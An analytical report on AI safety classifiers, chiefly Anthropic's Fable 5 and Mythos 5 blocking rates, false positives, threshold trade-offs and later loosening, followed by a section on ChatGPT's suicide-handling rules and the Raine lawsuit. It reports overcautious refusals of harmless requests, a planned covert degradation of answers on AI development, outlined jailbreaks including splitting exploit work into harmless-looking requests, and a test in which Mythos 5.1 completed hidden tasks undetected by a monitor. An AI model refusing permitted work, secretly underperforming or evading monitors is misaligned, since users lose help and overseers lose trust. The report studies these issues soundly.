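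The safety margin consists largely of low-risk dual-use requests, plus some benign requests that the classifiers block by mistake. Blocking penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, is a decision about what the classifiers should cover. A more accurate classifier would help someone whose debugging request is blocked by mistake, but not a penetration tester, whose requests can read exactly like a criminal's.

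Fallback to Opus makes a wide safety margin easier to justify. Suppose missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as flatly refusing a harmless one. To minimize expected harm, the classifier should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 0.01%. If an answer from Opus makes a false block only a fifth as bad, that threshold drops to about 0.002%, and the classifier should block more requests. Customers still bear part of the cost. Fable 5 was twice the price of the Opus models, and The Decoder noted that rerouted requests still counted towards the bill.

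### How often the classifiers blocked a request

Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. It recorded only 2% in its test of office work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collected further results, including some from the testing company Vals AI.

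| What the testers counted | Share blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|
| Office-type tasks (GDPval-AA) | 2% |
| Customers' sessions, according to Anthropic | under 5% |
| Intelligence Index tasks | about 8% |
| Long tasks for AI agents (Agents' Last Exam) | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Subject matter explains most of the spread. Few office tasks involve viruses or software exploits, but all of Vals AI's questions in those two fields did. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 fall back on most requests about biology and chemistry, so a fallback rate near 100% on biology questions means the classifier was working as intended.

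The rate is measured per session, so a session with fifty requests and one fallback counts once. The share of individual requests that fell back was therefore probably well below 5%. But the chance of triggering a classifier grows with the length of a task. If each step has a 0.4% chance of triggering one, a 100-step task has a 33% chance of doing so at least once.

The effect of a block depends on how someone uses the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers instead and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has switched on fallback. Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With fallback, it got 93.18% right. When refusals counted as failures, it got 55.56% and dropped from second place to 94th. The classifiers must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions. Since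 these are exam questions, nearly all the blocks were presumably false positives.

Each figure in the table counts correct blocks along with mistaken ones, so none is a false-positive rate. An average also doesn't show who is affected. A fallback rate of 4% could mean that every customer has one session in 25 affected, or that one customer in 25 has every session affected. The subject classifiers made the second pattern much more likely.

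### Locked-out defenders and biologists

Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Security veteran Matt Suiche said asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and suggested trying the question "What is protein?"

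Such blocks can also reduce safety, as spurious trips do in a chemical plant. A defender who can't use the best model may leave a flaw for an attacker to find. Anthropic shares the view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose vulnerabilities. Its trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks, but a small company's security team had to use Opus 4.8.

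Critics also doubted that the safeguards would stop the most dangerous people. Etay Maor of Cato Networks called them "speed bumps rather than barricades", because attackers with time and money will keep testing until they find a way through. Early tests partly supported him. Within hours of getting access, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one.

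The first argument for caution is the underlying model's ability to write exploits. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Falling back to Opus withholds most of that extra capability. The classifiers also seem to catch the great majority of undisguised attempts. In a test of exploit-writing against Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, though only after an average of 27 turns. All the runs involved the same 41 vulnerabilities, so they amount to far fewer than 410 independent tests.

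The classifiers also resisted deliberate evasion fairly well. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Classifiers this effective are worth having even if a few experts get past them, because slowing attackers gives the company more time to notice an attack.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping people develop new biological weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. One reason was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three generalists produced better plans than all three experts on plant disease. The result is only suggestive, because there were just six teams and none worked without the model, but it gives some reason to start with a wide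 safety margin while more evidence comes in.

Users whose requests were blocked were also no worse off than the day before launch, because they still had Opus 4.8. Everyone else got a better model sooner. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school wrote that Fable 5 outperformed basically every other public model he had used (Fortune, 2026).

These arguments justify blocking exploit development and advanced virology much better than they justify blocking "What is protein?" or a request for secure code. Answering the harmless requests is very unlikely to hurt anyone, so even a small inconvenience to the user is too much. Anthropic's better defence of those blocks is that its classifiers could not yet reliably separate such requests from dangerous ones, and that waiting until they could would have delayed the launch.

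### Hidden safeguards on AI development

Anthropic at first used no fallback for requests about building advanced AI models. According to the original system card, Fable 5 would instead give less effective help without telling the user, through methods that included rewriting the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Willison (2026) quoted the passage on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

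Anthropic's safety reason, according to the system card, was that it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. The measure also served its commercial interest, since its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company later cited national security as well, saying it did not want to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested the opposite rule, that the company with the best model should not use it for AI development and everyone else should be able to.

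Many researchers objected most to the secrecy. Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert called a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less capable and he isn't told. A researcher who received a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it.

Late on 10 June, Anthropic gave way and said flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and explained its original choice in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the statement, a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release it quickly "with very few false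 positives".

That trade-off is real, and it implies that the visible version would block more harmless requests. But hiding the safeguard would also have left Anthropic unable to check its own claim. A researcher who gets a degraded answer will probably blame the model or their own prompt, so false alarms would go as unnoticed as missed dangers.

The reversal did not satisfy Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

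### The suspension and the July return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards only within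 the safety margin, where the work is routine and defensive.

This account comes from a company whose main product was off the market, so it had a strong reason to play down the finding. But its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to check, and if the comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Under a severity scale Anthropic has since drafted, a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating.

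Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it blocks other techniques. Anthropic said that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

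*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, then, a large group of customers faced more false alarms so that the classifier could block something weaker models would do anyway. Under the cost rule, that would not be justified if the only harm from a miss were the harm an attacker could do. But a miss had just cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales, and the government had complained about it, which is unusual for a miss.

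Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocked. It promised to keep refining its safeguards to reduce false positives, and later narrowed the biology classifier so that it blocked far fewer benign requests.

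## Loosening Claude Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic loosened Fable's classifiers three times between August and November 2026. Each time, it announced how far the number of blocks had fallen but published much less about whether the classifiers now missed more.

| Date | Fall in blocks | What stayed blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Biology: about 85% since launch | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
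| 1 September (Fable 5.1) | Cybersecurity: about 60% per session in Claude Code | Penetration testing, writing exploits, searching compiled programs for flaws |
| 9 November (Fable 5.2) | Compared with Fable 5.1, cybersecurity about 60%, biology about 40% | Penetration testing, writing exploits, most biology research |

### The August biology update

At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to a weaker model, which became a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a user who complained that even after the update, the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users had seen sessions stop mid-task.

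Anthropic began by rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should block and allow. Over several weeks, staff described the harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then used the revised rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for their research.

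Dual-use requests are hard to sort because legitimate research can involve dangerous material. Anyone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can describe a weapons project in the same terms. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

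Given the 85% figure, if the new classifier still catches every dangerous or dual-use request that the launch version caught, those requests made up at most 15% of the biology fallbacks at launch. The other 85% or more were questions that Anthropic is now happy for Fable to answer.

In September, the company used the same figure more narrowly, reporting 85% fewer blocks on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both versions could be true if nearly all the original fallbacks concerned such questions, or if blocks on more serious requests also fell, which would be less welcome.

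### Source code and compiled programs

The September update came with a new model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because the model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. The classifiers still block searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that users install. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary.

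This change in scope altered what counts as a failure. The Amazon researchers whose report led to the June suspension had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. By September, Anthropic's policy let anyone ask Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code. The security company Gray Swan attacked the new model with software that got it to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic did not count these results as failures, because its policy now allowed them.

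The change also makes it harder to interpret the claim that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives". Anthropic's system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. In July, the company was deliberately blocking a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, including some searches for flaws. Some of the 60% reduction therefore comes from allowing requests that Anthropic previously meant to block.

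Permitting these searches was still reasonable, because Opus 5 already allowed them for everyone and was about as good at them. In a test on open-source projects, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of trials, and Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, found one in 78.7%. Blocking the searches on Fable 5.1 would have kept very little from attackers. The gap was much larger for exploits. Mythos 5.1 turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 98.0% of trials, against 52.4% for Opus 5, and Anthropic kept exploit development blocked.

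### Fable 5.2

Anthropic cut blocks again with Fable 5.2, recording about 55% fewer than with Fable 5.1 in early tests across three products (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If the successive reductions apply to the same kind of traffic, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16 cybersecurity requests for every 100 that Fable 5 blocked before September, and about 9 biology requests for every 100 it blocked at launch. These estimates are rough because the September figure covers sessions in one product and the November figure covers three.

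Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but its models have become better at finding flaws, which weakens the case for letting everyone search source code. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4% and Opus 5.5 missed 18.7%. A security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

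If Fable 5.2 permits the same searches as Fable 5.1, attackers can now use it to find flaws that they would miss with Opus. Defenders can find them too, and may well benefit more. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of its earlier scans, and that each round of repairs had left fewer and subtler bugs.

### How much was better detection?

Anthropic's documents allow only a partial answer:

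| Update | Better detection | Looser threshold | Scope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claimed, without a miss rate | Yes, according to Anthropic's diagram | Yes, for everyday and some clinical questions |
| September | Likely | Possible | Yes, for searches of source code |
| November | Possible | Possible | Unclear |

The diagram in the August announcement arranges requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. At launch, the classifier's boundary was far to the benign side, and the update moved it towards the dual-use requests, which narrowed the safety margin. Anthropic also says the classifier got better at telling benign questions from subtly different dual-use ones. Both explanations could be true, and the rewritten rules also contributed, since the company had originally meant to block nearly all biology and now meant to allow much of it. The announcement does not break down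 the 85% by cause.

For September, the main unknown is how many of the previously blocked requests were searches of source code. Suppose Fable 5 blocked 100 cybersecurity requests, and Fable 5.1 would allow all the source-code searches among them but still block 40 of the rest. If 40 of the 100 were source-code searches, the new permission removed 40 blocks and other changes removed 20 of the remaining 60. If only 10 were, other changes removed 50 of the remaining 90. Anthropic could settle the question by counting the source-code searches among the requests it blocked.

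One of its tests does separate the effect of the new permission from that of the other changes. Staff sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those spent installing patches or responding to an attack. Anthropic already regarded this work as benign in July, so the new permission cannot explain any change in how much of it was blocked. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5 did.

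Either better detection or a looser threshold could have produced that result. The system card suggests better detection, since it says Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater abilities. However, it does not specify what the margin is wider than. The same passage compares the safeguards with those of Opus 5, which trigger less often, so the margin may be wider than Opus 5's but still narrower than Fable 5's.

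### Full marks on harmful requests

To check for misses, Anthropic ran the classifiers on a set of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, covering the uses it prohibits and the high-risk dual uses it blocks for the general public. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every exchange.

A perfect score makes a large loss of protection unlikely, at least for requests like those in the set. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent examples without a miss would put the miss rate at no more than about 0.3%. But the test is poorly suited to detecting a narrower safety margin. The pressure vessel that bursts at 30 bar, for example, has a trip set at 24. If an engineer moves the trip to 29 bar, the margin shrinks from 6 bar to 1, but the trip will still pass when technicians test it by raising the pressure to 30.

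A classifier can pass its test in the same way. Suppose the harmful test examples all score between 8 and 10 for suspicion, and the company raises the threshold from 3 to 6. Recall on the test stays at 100%, but a disguised harmful request that scores 5 now gets through. The company therefore also needs to test the classifier on harmful requests that look nearly harmless.

Anthropic used real traffic to test how its safeguards handle searches for vulnerabilities, and a language model graded the samples. Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of the forbidden searches of binaries, so the test was hard enough to reveal misses. However, the samples came only from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged. Requests that those probes missed could not appear in the test, and the first stage of the blocking system is a similar probe.

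### Attacks on the September safeguards

Attack tests are more informative about the margin, because attackers deliberately make harmful requests look safe. Anthropic's automated attacker is a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse. It can call the protected model up to 400 times, sees when the safeguards block it, and can go back to an earlier point to try another approach. Its goals include encrypting a victim's files and stealing data, and a program checks whether it succeeds.

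Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. The comparison is fair because Anthropic reran the test on both models after revising the tasks, but eight runs per model could miss a small difference. Fable 5.1 could still carry more risk, because a successful attacker would gain access to a model that is better at writing exploits.

Outside testers found few failures. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 100 harmful and 100 dual-use requests for information and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. With no failures in 100 harmful requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

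Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities and never obtained a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers divided the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw, testing the fix or explaining how a class of vulnerability works. None of the requests to Fable 5.1 disclosed the target or the overall goal. In four of the ten sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

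Lowering the threshold would do little to stop this method, because each request is harmless by itself. Permitting more defensive work gives an attacker who uses it more material. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help, and it may be right, since the vulnerabilities were already public. The company could check this by giving the same testers only the weaker model.

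### The missing biology figure

The published evidence on misses is much better for cybersecurity than for biology:

| Test | Published result |
|---|---|
| Harmful cybersecurity set, Fable 5.1 | No misses |
| Gray Swan's harmful queries, Fable 5.1 | 0 useful answers in 100 |
| Gray Swan's dual-use queries, Fable 5.1 | 2 useful answers in 100 |
| Amazon's technique, Fable 5 in July | Under 1% missed |
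| Harmful and dual-use biology after the August update | No figure |

In its August announcement, Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research biology. That could describe a recall of 99% or 95%, and the difference matters. Suppose the update keeps 85,000 harmless questions from falling back to Opus 5 over a period in which 10 dangerous requests arrive. If recall fell from 99% to 95%, expected misses would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The update would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 210,000 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback.

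Anthropic says misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so this is where readers most need a recall figure. Most misses would probably do far less harm, because one answer seldom gives anyone a weapon. An overall recall figure would probably not help attackers, though there is a security argument for withholding details that would. Anthropic published an overall figure for cybersecurity three weeks later.

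### Looking for misuse after the answer

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way for Anthropic to look for misuse that gets through in ordinary use, which blocking tests cannot detect. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the user requested something harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words.

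On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag about 780 of those and about 10,000 others. Only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's, so self-assessment works best as a first filter. Anthropic could then run the stronger classifier on about 11,000 conversations instead of a million.

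These rates measure agreement between two automated systems, and both may overlook the same misuse. Claude is also assessing a conversation in which it has just answered. If an attacker has tricked Claude into treating a harmful request as innocent, Claude may repeat the mistake in its assessment. The method also would not easily catch people who, like the testers at Trajectory Labs, spread a task over separate conversations that each look harmless.

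Even so, self-assessment is useful. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. The records could also help with the missing figure from August, since Anthropic could compare the rate of harmful conversations that Claude answered before and after each update. It would need to grade both periods with the same model, because a newer Claude may be better at recognising harm.

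Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is reassuring about Fable, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of that period, and the report presents notable cases that Anthropic detected, so it doesn't show how much misuse went undetected. It also ends before the September update. Outsiders can help fill the gap, since Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around its cybersecurity safeguards through the bug-reporting service HackerOne.

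### Gaps in Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic has also had a lapse, disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), that resembles an unrecorded bypass in a chemical plant. Its biology classifiers were off for 133 million contractor chats, and so was the logging that would have made harmful ones easy to find later (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

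To review the conversations, Anthropic had Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The finding is encouraging, but it depends heavily on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous biology, since Sonnet 5 chose what staff would read.

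Anthropic also uses Opus 4.8 to check how its models behave when its own staff use them, and it has published a kind of miss rate for this monitoring. In a test described in the September system card, Mythos 5.1 tried to complete hidden tasks while an Opus 4.8 monitor looked for signs of them. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% of the time with it on.

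According to the same card, Anthropic's August risk report raised from very low to low its estimate of the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The company said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The test shows that a monitor Anthropic relies on can miss a sizeable share of what it is meant to detect, which is a reason to want a figure for biology too. But neither the test nor the estimate concerns customers' requests, so they do not show that Fable's classifiers miss harmful ones.

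### Pressure from customers and competitors

There is good evidence that Anthropic had commercial reasons to reduce blocks. On its launch page for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it was responding to customers' feedback on safeguards, price and data retention. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes no unhappy customer directly, but reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla is not a neutral witness, because his business benefits when customers use several models. OpenAI was also preparing to release its Astra model, and many people expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing that month. Axios concluded that Anthropic was doing a lot to retain customers.

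Anthropic says it loosened the classifiers because false positives frustrate legitimate users. At launch, it had promised to make them more precise, so the updates were not simply a response to later complaints. Anthropic also wants defenders to be able to scan their own code. These aims are compatible with its commercial ones. When a patient asks about a blood test and gets a weaker model's answer, both the patient and Anthropic are worse off, and blocking the question protects hardly anyone.

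The remaining blocks suggest that customers did not get everything they wanted. Penetration testers and drug researchers also pay for AI, but Anthropic kept blocking their most sensitive work on Fable. It asks them to apply to verification programmes that can give them access to Mythos, and it had widened these programmes by November. If its checks on applicants work, the company can serve a profitable market without making the same abilities available to everybody.

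The change to data retention looks more like a concession. Anthropic had developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that looks for misuse in conversations that stay in the customer's own cloud storage. It was not ready on 1 September, so the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. The classifiers could presumably still block requests as they arrived, but Anthropic would have had no stored conversations to search for patterns later.

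*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new system entered public beta on 24 November and can detect misuse spread across many requests. By default, the customer does any human review. Anthropic could have made these customers wait the twelve weeks until the beta, but chose to let them use its most capable public model without the system.

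## ChatGPT's handling of suicide and self-harm

When Fable 5's classifiers block a harmless request, the customer usually gets an answer from a weaker model. A false refusal can do much more harm when somebody tells a chatbot that they want to die. If OpenAI's ChatGPT refuses to discuss this, it may turn away a person who has told nobody else, but if it keeps talking, it may give dangerous information, reinforce the person's despair or take the place of someone who could help. Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, warned that a chatbot's empathetic tone can feel helpful to teenagers while delaying real intervention.

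Both kinds of error in the cost rule can therefore do serious harm, which makes it hard to choose a threshold for refusing. But ChatGPT can decline to describe a method of suicide and still listen, ask how the person is and give the number of a crisis line. What to withhold and whether to keep talking are separate decisions, though people arguing over OpenAI's rules often treat them as one.

### OpenAI's written rules

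OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI released the first draft in May 2024 and a major update in February 2025, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The table starts with older guidelines quoted in a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025.

| Date | Self-harm | The conversation |
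|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024, according to the lawsuit | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" | No separate instruction quoted |
| 8 May 2024 | Do not encourage or enable it | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, do not change or quit the conversation |
| 12 February 2025 | Same ban, moved to a section on risky situations | Much the same, but "never" change or quit |
| 27 October 2025 | Same ban, plus a supportive response to indirect signs of risk | Same |
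| 18 December 2025 | Extra care with users aged 13 to 17 | More encouragement for teenagers to seek help offline |

The first draft, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec*, separated rules, which developers and users could not override, from defaults, which they could. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a rule, while the instruction to stay in the conversation was a default. If the two conflicted, the ban was supposed to take precedence.

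Examples in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) show what the company meant by staying in the conversation. When a user asks for painless ways to die, ChatGPT should decline, express concern and suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. When a user admits to suicidal thoughts, OpenAI counts it as a violation to call the subject uncomfortable and propose another, or to do nothing more than disclaim being a therapist and give a helpline number. These rules are sensible for a single exchange, but they don't cover a supportive conversation that continues for months while the person gets worse.

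Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. In *Helping people when they need it most*, posted that month, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations. It also admitted that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. OpenAI did not say how far it moved them or how many more harmless messages the new thresholds would flag.

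A week later, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Unlike Anthropic's fallback, this sends flagged conversations to a more careful model, so a user flagged by mistake loses little and OpenAI can flag more conversations.

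The October revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly lowered the threshold. ChatGPT should now respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if they haven't mentioned suicide. In OpenAI's example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. Some people who ask this will only want a rope and will get an unnecessary expression of concern, but that is a much less serious error than ignoring a person in danger.

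### Altman's announcement and the rules on age

On 14 October 2025, while OpenAI was tightening these rules, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would "relax restrictions" on ChatGPT. Verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. This would widen the range of permitted content but leave the ban on enabling self-harm in place. The Model Spec of 27 October still barred erotica in most contexts and described a mode for adults as something OpenAI was exploring.

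The Raine family's lawyers objected that erotic chatbots would deepen the emotional bonds that they say make ChatGPT dangerous. Their concern is reasonable, because allowing a new kind of use can create a new risk even if every existing safeguard stays in place. To find out whether it does, OpenAI would have to measure emotional dependence among the adults who used the erotic mode.

In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. They put safety ahead of other goals when the two conflict, and call for stronger guardrails on subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating and romantic roleplay. OpenAI was also introducing a model that predicts a user's age. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers, and adults have to verify their age to leave it. OpenAI chose to inconvenience some adults to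 miss fewer teenagers, but its announcement gave no error rate for either group.

OpenAI kept adding protections in 2026. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it promised that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user might need support. Parents could already receive such notifications about their teenagers. OpenAI has also tested "safety summaries" as part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, its testers had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries didn't make ChatGPT noticeably overcautious, though a preference test could easily miss a small rise in unnecessary crisis messages.

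### What the Raine family alleges

The original complaint accused OpenAI of rushing its GPT-4o model to market without adequate testing. In October 2025, the family's lawyers alleged that OpenAI had deliberately removed protections against suicide twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, each time to increase user engagement (summarised in their *News Alert*, 2025). This changed the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

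The published rules support part of this account. If the lawyers quote the older guidelines correctly, OpenAI replaced an outright refusal with an instruction to keep talking. Futurism describes the same change. The lawyers are also right that by February 2025 suicide was not in the category of fully disallowed content, and that the ban appeared under a heading about taking care in risky situations.

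Two of their other claims don't match the text. They describe staying engaged as ChatGPT's primary directive and the ban on encouraging self-harm as secondary, but in May 2024 the ban was a rule and staying engaged was a default. They also argue that the February version let ChatGPT help with suicide as long as death was not imminent. That version has a separate passage on preventing imminent harm, but its ban on enabling self-harm applies whether or not the harm is imminent, and OpenAI gave the ban the same authority as before.

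The lawyers may still be right about what ChatGPT did, because a written rule doesn't guarantee a model's behaviour. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, although parts of the Spec came from documents the company had used in training. The dates of the published versions don't establish whether or when the model changed.

To show that engagement rose, the lawyers give figures for Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT:

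| Month in 2025 | Chats a day | Share with self-harm language |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
| April | 300 | 17% |

If these numbers are accurate, chats with self-harm language rose from fewer than one a day to about 50 a day. Any system that reviewed his conversations as a whole should have detected the increase. But the figures don't show that the February rules caused it, since a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more, and more often about self-harm, under either version of the rules. Comparing similar users before and after the change would give better evidence, but only OpenAI has the data to do that.

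The evidence on motive is even weaker. The lawyers say OpenAI cut safety testing short to beat Google's Gemini, and they interpret the instruction not to quit the conversation as a way to hold users' attention. OpenAI's stated aim in the same passage was for users to feel heard and find support. The instruction could serve both purposes, and the published rules don't show which one mattered, though internal documents might.

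### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted selectively from chats that needed more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal.

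According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of the product at least partly caused any harm, and that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The claim that such use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Model Spec, which already included example replies to users who ask about suicide.

The figure of 100 referrals is small relative to the number of chats that contained self-harm language. By the family's count, Adam Raine had about 680 such chats in March and another 560 in the first 11 days of April. Even if all 100 referrals fell in those six weeks, ChatGPT would have made about one for every twelve of these chats. The two sides may be counting different things, and nobody would want a helpline number in every reply. But a bare referral is inadequate under OpenAI's own rules, so the count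 doesn't show whether ChatGPT followed them. The rest of each reply matters more, and the court will have to read the transcripts to judge it.

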